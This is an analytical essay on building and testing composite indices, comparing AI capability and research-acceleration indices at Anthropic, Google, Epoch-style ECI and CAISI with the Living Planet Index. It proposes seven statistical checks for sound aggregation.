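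Something like a missed alarm may have happened in 2026. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI was speeding up its research, but still by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either the index or the indicator, so reporting a factor below two gave readers a false impression of precision.

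The choice of comparison can also hide a speed-up. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk from automated research as low, partly because the model's ability to speed up research was "in line with current trends". But if each of four successive models raises the pace by 20%, none of them looks exceptional beside the last, even though the pace has more than doubled (1.2⁴ = 2.07). The policy's own baseline avoids this problem by using a pace from before AI contributed much, as does the LPI by measuring every year against 1970.

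By November, Anthropic had warned in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met it. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic still had not declared the threshold crossed when it released its next models.

### A steady line at Google DeepMind

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), in its findings on risks from automated research, describes no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own research. It also says that AI is taking over some parts of the work while people remain involved. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment. The assessment helps Google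 decide whether automated research calls for stronger precautions.

An index can rise at a constant rate even when AI contributes a large share of the progress. Suppose that progress from human work slows from 14 points a year to 10 because the remaining problems are harder, while AI adds 4. The index still rises by 14 points a year, although AI now accounts for 29% of the progress.

Extra computing power may explain an above-trend score, but anyone who adjusts for it has to make the same adjustment to the earlier models that set the trend. Otherwise a company can explain away each early sign of acceleration, and the index will never serve as a warning. The opposite mistake is to treat a single jump from an unusually large training run as a lasting change of pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power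 did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic.

Anthropic's and Google's findings could both be right, because the companies may be improving at different rates. But each company uses its own tests and scale, so outsiders cannot check this by comparing the two indices directly.

### The case for these indices

The alternative to a flawed index is often an unstated judgement. Mowshowitz describes most decisions about risk levels in Anthropic's system cards as "a function of vibes", though he thinks the results are usually good. Critics at least have something specific to dispute when a number has a published method. Because Anthropic had committed itself to a threshold of a factor of two, METR and Cotra could argue that it had reached that threshold.

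Publishing an index can also change what companies do. The Future of Life Institute (2026) wants its scorecard to make safety practices visible and comparable, and so to put reputational pressure on companies. There is some evidence that companies care. Five of them answered the institute's survey for the first time for the winter 2025 edition, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), and five of nine did so in 2026.

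Readers can rework a public index for their own purposes, for example by dividing the incident count by the number of users or replacing a company's average grade with its worst one. The incident databases and the scorecard also repeat their measurements, so a reader who disagrees with the method can apply the same correction to each edition.

The companies' internal indices mostly lack these advantages. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but not most of the key evidence, which Anthropic redacted to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders can see that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, but they can't refit the index to check which end is more credible.

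## What sound aggregation requires

Outsiders can't refit the AI companies' internal indices, but anyone who builds an index can test it before publishing. Seven checks would catch most of the faults described so far. Index-makers or their critics already use some version of each check, but they rarely apply all seven to the same index.

### 1. State the quantity and the decision

The standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre for people who compare countries on subjects such as competitiveness or sustainability. It warns that "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured", and advises index-makers to start from what they want to know rather than the data they happen to have.

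"AI capability" is too vague to test, unlike "the yearly change in the odds that the best public model completes a software task from this list." Reynolds argues that a score is evidence only for a particular claim, and is never good or bad evidence in itself. The same result can be strong evidence that a model will succeed on more questions of the same kind but weak evidence that it will succeed in professional work.

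How accurate an index has to be depends on the decision it informs. Someone choosing a model for office work can tolerate an error of a few points. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the speed of progress, and an index that could be 10% off cannot distinguish a factor of 1.9 from one of 2.1.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis began using separate indices to compare current models and to track progress. The main drawback is less publicity, because "an average decline in monitored vertebrate populations" makes a duller headline than the claim that humanity has wiped out most wild animals.

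### 2. Recompute the index under all reasonable choices

The OECD's method is to make the index-maker's choices at random, many times over, and see how far the result moves. Its worked example is the Technology Achievement Index, in which the United Nations ranked countries on eight measures such as patents, internet use and years of schooling. For 23 leading countries, each run picked:

- one of three ways to combine the measures
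- one of three weighting methods
- one of 20 experts to supply the weights, if the method needed them
- one of three ways to put the measures on a common scale
- at most one measure to leave out

On average, countries moved almost three places from their published ranks. Even with equal weights, South Korea ranked fifth under a plain average and 16th under a geometric mean. The OECD concluded that the index was not robust if experts really disagreed this much about how to build it.

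This first stage is called uncertainty analysis. The second, sensitivity analysis, finds out which choices cause the movement. The two are often confused, according to *Sensitivity analysis*, a chapter of an online guide to composite indicators. For each choice X and result Y, the OECD calculates

share due to X = V(E(Y | X)) / V(Y)

Here V is the variance and E(Y | X) is the average result when X is fixed and all the other choices vary. If that average changes a lot from one option for X to another, X has a large effect on the result. A second version of the formula adds the effects that X has only in combination with other choices.

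| Choice | Share on its own | Share with combinations |
|---|---|---|
| How to combine the measures | 24.5% | 42.5% |
| Which measure to leave out | 14.8% | 43.5% |
| Which expert | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| Weighting method | 3.8% | 32.7% |
| Common scale | 0.0% | 0.8% |

(The last column adds up to more than 100% because each combined effect counts towards every choice involved.)

Half of the movement in the rankings comes from combinations of choices, so an index-maker who varies one choice at a time would miss that half. The table also shows that agreement on the aggregation method would help most. When the OECD assumed that everyone had agreed on a plain weighted average, the rankings became much more stable.

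The OECD handbook left indices that run over time to future editions. To test a trend, an index-maker can use the yearly change as Y instead of a country's rank. For the LPI, four choices of minimum number of counts, two treatments of zeros and four starting years would give 32 versions. Comparing their yearly rates is fairer than comparing their total changes, because an index that starts later has had less time to fall.

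All this is easy to compute. Ho and colleagues report that fitting their model usually takes a few seconds, and the Joint Research Centre offers software, the COIN Tool, that carries out many of the handbook's recommendations. Agreeing on which choices are reasonable is harder. The width of the resulting range depends on which options someone decided to include, so it is not a margin of error in the usual sense. An index-maker could make a rival's index look useless by including absurd options, or make their own look solid by including only close variants. Whoever runs the analysis therefore needs to give a reason for each option.

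### What the proposed repairs do to the Living Planet Index

Toszogyova and colleagues recalculated the LPI under many different settings. The table converts their results for the whole world into total declines.

| Setting | Decline since 1970 |
|---|---|
| Published method | 67% |
| Only populations with at least 5 counts | 53% |
| Only populations with at least 10 counts | 41% |
| Zeros treated as missing | 48% |
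| No weights for numbers of species | 23% |

(The paper gives the differences as percentages, but they are percentage points of the 1970 level.)

Every version shows a decline, so the decline itself is much more certain than its size. The last row is a sensitivity test, not a correction, because without the weights the well-studied animals of Europe and North America dominate again. The marine index then ends 36% above its 1970 level.

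The two main repairs that Toszogyova and colleagues propose are removing zeros and requiring a reasonable number of counts for each population. When they applied both, with a minimum of five counts, they found a considerably smaller decline than the published one. Removing zeros also widened some margins of error enough to include the possibility of no change.

They also want the LPI's makers to repeat the calculation with different groupings of regions and animals. In an unweighted version of the land index, using five regions and three animal groups instead of six and four made the decline 6.3 points smaller. Their other suggestions include a later base year, more weight for populations with more counts, and a test that removes every population that is the only one representing its group. They also corrected several errors in the published code, which hardly affected the global index but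 noticeably changed some indices for a single region or animal group.

The repairs don't establish that the true decline is nearer 41% than 67%, because a stricter filter also changes which animals are in the index. The decline should be reported as a range until someone separates that effect from the effect of sparse counting.

### 3. Drop each component and each source

Leung and colleagues showed that removing 2.4% of populations could reverse the Living Planet Index's trend, and the index's makers now recalculate it leaving out one population or one species at a time. An AI index can be tested the same way, by refitting it with one benchmark left out at a time. With the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used, this would take a few minutes.

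They also refitted their index on 100 random selections of benchmarks. With all the benchmarks, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale. Across the random selections, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. A different but equally sensible set of tests could make progress look about a fifth slower or a sixth faster.

Random selections rarely remove everything that comes from one source, so an index-maker should also drop whole groups: all the benchmarks by one author, all the scores that developers reported themselves, or all the models from one company. In Costa's audit, removing METR would leave only 19 of 71 quantitative results.

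Ho and colleagues compared recent benchmarks on which leading developers publish results with those on which they don't. If developers were tuning models to the first group, capabilities estimated from it should be higher. They were higher by 0.12 units, or about two and a half months of progress. But random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences this large, so this is not clear evidence of tuning.

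Influence tests can also expose double counting. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight in their method, even though the questions would not change. A test-maker who publishes results by subject could unintentionally cause this.

An index-maker should publish how far the index moves without an influential component, but keep the component in the index, since it may be the most accurate one.

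### 4. Carry dependence into the margin of error

The LPI's margin of error comes from redrawing the species in each animal group at random, 100 times. This treats each species as independent evidence. A simple improvement is to redraw whole clusters, such as all the populations in one survey programme, so that data series with shared errors enter or leave the calculation together.

Suppose an AI index averages 40 benchmarks from eight authors, with five each, and that errors have a correlation of 0.4 between benchmarks by the same author and none otherwise. The variance of the average is then larger than for independent benchmarks by a factor of

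1 + (5 − 1) × 0.4 = 2.6

The true margin of error is wider by the square root of this figure, a factor of 1.6. Resampling by author would capture the difference, which resampling individual benchmarks would miss.

This method leaves the index unchanged and widens only the margin of error. It therefore avoids Pescott's objection that the correlated effect model may estimate a different average from the one readers expect. But it needs a reasonable number of clusters, and the index-maker has to know what they are. An index-maker who doesn't know the source of the shared errors can instead assume several correlations, such as 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, and report the margin of error for each.

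The drawback is that an index-maker who has advertised a clear trend may have to replace it with one that could be zero, as happened with all ten wildlife datasets that Johnson and colleagues re-estimated.

### 5. Plan the links between versions

When an index changes its tests, researchers can check whether the new version stretches the scale by comparing the scores of models that took both versions. Costa calculated how reliably they can detect stretching from the existing links between versions. A slope of 1 between the two sets of scores means no stretching, and "power" is the chance of detecting a departure from 1 as large as the one Costa found.

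| Link | Common systems | Power | Systems needed to detect a 10% departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon, version 1.0 to 1.1 | 7 | 63% | 31 |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro, on the log-odds scale | 6 | 6% | 23 |

With either link, a departure must be around 25% to have an 80% chance of being detected, the same standard used in the last column. A 10% departure is worth detecting because it would shorten a doubling time from 109 days to 99 without any change in the models.

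The figures of 23 and 31 assume that new systems would be as noisy and as widely spread as the current ones. A planned panel can do better by choosing systems far apart. The standard error of the slope is

σ / (s × √(n − 1))

where σ is the noise, s is the spread of the systems' old scores and n is the number of systems. Doubling the spread reduces the error as much as going from seven systems to 25. Costa therefore recommends choosing common systems from across the old score range and from different model families.

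The old scores have errors too, which flatten the fitted line. If a tenth of the variation in old scores is noise, a true slope of 1 will appear as 0.9 on average, which is the kind of departure from 1 the panel is meant to detect. Costa's fit treats the old scores as exact, but Costa says a method that allows for errors in both versions would be better.

Costa also suggests a permanent panel of open-weight models, which researchers can rerun whenever a test changes. But open-weight models do poorly on some of the newest tests, so the panel would also need closed models to cover the top of the range. Someone would have to test these before their developers withdrew them.

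This step takes the most work of the seven. Running 31 models on METR's original 170 tasks, with its usual eight attempts per task, would take about 42,000 attempts for one version. The longest tasks take a skilled person more than a day.

### 6. Test the index on data with a known trend

Because the true pace of AI progress is unknown, Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their index could detect a sudden speed-up. They simulated models whose capabilities rose steadily and then accelerated, along with benchmarks whose difficulty rose at a constant pace. In the example they describe, each model took a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. They fitted the index to the scores alone, drew two joined lines through the frontier, and counted a speed-up as detected if the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold.

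With a realistic amount of noise, the index detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months when all models accelerated. Raising the noise from half to four times the realistic level made detection take 4.1 times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. A fourfold speed-up took nearly as long to detect as a twofold one.

They then simulated progress with no speed-up at all. The method still reported one in 38% of cases on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose that one period in five contains a real speed-up and that the method detects 90% of them. Only 37% of its alarms would then be correct:

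0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.38) = 0.37

Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to prompt further investigation, not as proof. On the real data, they found a 1.95-fold speed-up in 2024, just below their threshold of two. Anthropic also compares a ratio of slopes with two, so it would be useful to know the false-alarm rate of its internal index.

The simulation was also simpler than reality because a single number determined each model's ability. A harder test would let models improve at constant but different rates in knowledge and reasoning while the benchmarks shifted from measuring knowledge to measuring reasoning. If the index showed a speed-up under those conditions, that result would strengthen the case that the change in tests caused part of the apparent acceleration in 2024.

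The two teams that tested the LPI on simulated populations disagreed because they meant different things by "stable". Anyone building an index therefore has to decide what "no change" means before simulating it, which is another reason to define the quantity first. The simulations take little computing power, but designing the simulated data takes some skill, and an unreliable index can pass an easy test.

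### 7. Publish the parts beside the total

Two very different sets of results can produce nearly the same index score. In the Technology Achievement Index, Finland scored 74 and Japan 70. The OECD gives these results for some of the components, on a scale where the best country gets 100 and the worst gets 0.

| | Finland | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 19 | 100 |
| Internet | 86 | 21 |
| University students in science and engineering | 100 | 36 |
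| Whole index | 74 | 70 |

A minister in either country would learn more from the first three rows than from the last. Reynolds argues more generally that a report has to keep whatever detail later decisions will need, because nobody can recover it from an average. For a wildlife index, that detail includes the shares of populations that are rising, falling and stable. For an AI benchmark, it includes whether a model that scores 60% always solves the same 60% of tasks or solves each task 60% of the time.

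Publishing an index's component scores has little downside, even when the test questions are secret, because the scores can be published without them. The greater risk is that readers will treat every small difference as meaningful, so each score also needs a margin of error.

### Four scores instead of one

Some researchers go further and estimate several abilities at once. The four-skill version of the ECI was developed because no single scale can correctly rank AI models and people on both abstract puzzles and hard science questions. Most people get nearly all the puzzles right and do little better than chance on the science questions, while many models do the reverse.

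The model gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark four weights, a₁ to a₄:

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

Here d is the benchmark's difficulty and g is the score from random guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options per question. The software estimated the abilities and weights together, and the researchers then named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

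| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Hard science questions, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and office tasks | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Unclear, as no leading model has taken the main tests |

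These results explain why people looking at the same models can disagree about whether AI has overtaken humans. The four-axis version also predicted held-out scores much better than the single-axis version. The first row is probably out of date, since GPT-6 Astra came close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3 a month later.

The data are barely enough to support four axes. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six. At first, repeated runs of the software produced different axes, so the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last.

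Even then, four of the ten runs settled on a second solution that fits the scores equally well. It has the same axes but places the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently. In the first solution, the best models pass a committee of experts on agentic tasks by mid-2027. In the second, they will soon pass every human group on those tasks but are still below average people on the puzzles. Someone who ran the software only once could have published either result without knowing about the other.

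The assumption about new releases also makes the pace of progress harder to measure. Unlike the ECI, the four-axis version has improvement over time built in, so where scores are scarce, part of its trend comes from that assumption. It is better suited to showing where models are strong and weak than whether progress has sped up.

### CAISI's fixed agents and budgets

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) combined several of the seven steps when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to estimate how far Chinese models were behind American ones. It chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them for their results, and included some that are not public.

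CAISI applies IRT to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks, and gives every task the same slope. A 200-point gain on its published scale therefore always triples the odds of success. This gives the scale a clear meaning, but only if the tasks separate models about equally sharply.

CAISI uses explicit weights. The five subject areas count equally, as do the benchmarks within each area, so splitting a maths test in two would not give maths more influence. CAISI also runs its agentic tests with the same basic agent software for every model and limits how much text a model can process to 500,000 or one million weighted tokens (fragments of text), depending on the test. This removes the kind of dispute that arose over ARC-AGI-3, where two setups put different models in first place.

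CAISI published other results beside the total, which it gives as an Elo rating with a 95% margin of error.

| | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |
| Translating software (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Competition maths (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
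| Total | 1,260 ± 28 | 800 ± 28 |

The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12.5 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, but on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, it looked level with American models only about two months old. The choice of tests matters because the two models are nearly equal on maths but far apart on security and unpublished software tasks.

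An influence test would still be worthwhile. The security puzzles are the only cyber test among the nine benchmarks in CAISI's detailed results, so an index built from those nine would give them as much weight as the three maths competitions combined. CAISI also had to estimate DeepSeek's 32% score from a subset of the puzzles.

The choice of token limit can also change the measured trend. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the institute found that time horizons doubled every 40 to 50 days with a limit of 50 million tokens, compared with 67 to 91 days with a lower limit. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a tight limit hides part of their advantage. The institute therefore tests models at a range of limits, which is more expensive but shows how much the results depend on the limit.

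### Would such an index be too complicated to use?

The LPI succeeded because people could grasp it at once. A wildlife charity that published 32 versions of its index would probably get less attention, and a minister who saw them might conclude that scientists know nothing. Complexity also creates mistakes. Toszogyova and colleagues found errors in the LPI's code, and the four-axis version of the ECI has a second solution, which a simple average could not have.

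Most of the extra work can go in an appendix, however, where specialists can use it to check the headline. The headline needs only a number and a range, such as "a decline of 67%, or between 41% and 67% under other treatments of the data". Weather forecasters similarly run many simulations and publish one chance of rain.

A more radical alternative is to publish no single number. The OECD describes a long-running dispute between "aggregators", who think a summary can capture something real and win public attention, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at a good set of separate measures because they consider any weights arbitrary. Costa sides with the non-aggregators on AI. After reviewing 16 kinds of measurement, from computing power to field experiments at work, Costa concludes that none can replace the others and recommends a portfolio of measures.

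The non-aggregators are right about risk, where separate ratings with separate thresholds are more useful than an average, but their case is weaker for capability. Readers given 40 separate scores will still form an overall impression, often from the scores a developer chose to advertise. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks made its model look six months closer to the frontier than CAISI's choice did. When critics complained about the data behind the Human Development Index, the United Nations Development Programme rightly called this "an argument for improving the data, not abandoning the index" in 1992.

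The amount of care should depend on the claim. A monthly ranking of models needs only a clear purpose, a few alternative weightings, a leave-one-out test and a table of components, all of which a spreadsheet can handle. A claim that progress has sped up also needs realistic margins of error, planned links between versions and a published false-alarm rate. These take a lot of work, but an error in the index can do serious harm if it causes a model to be delayed needlessly or released too soon.
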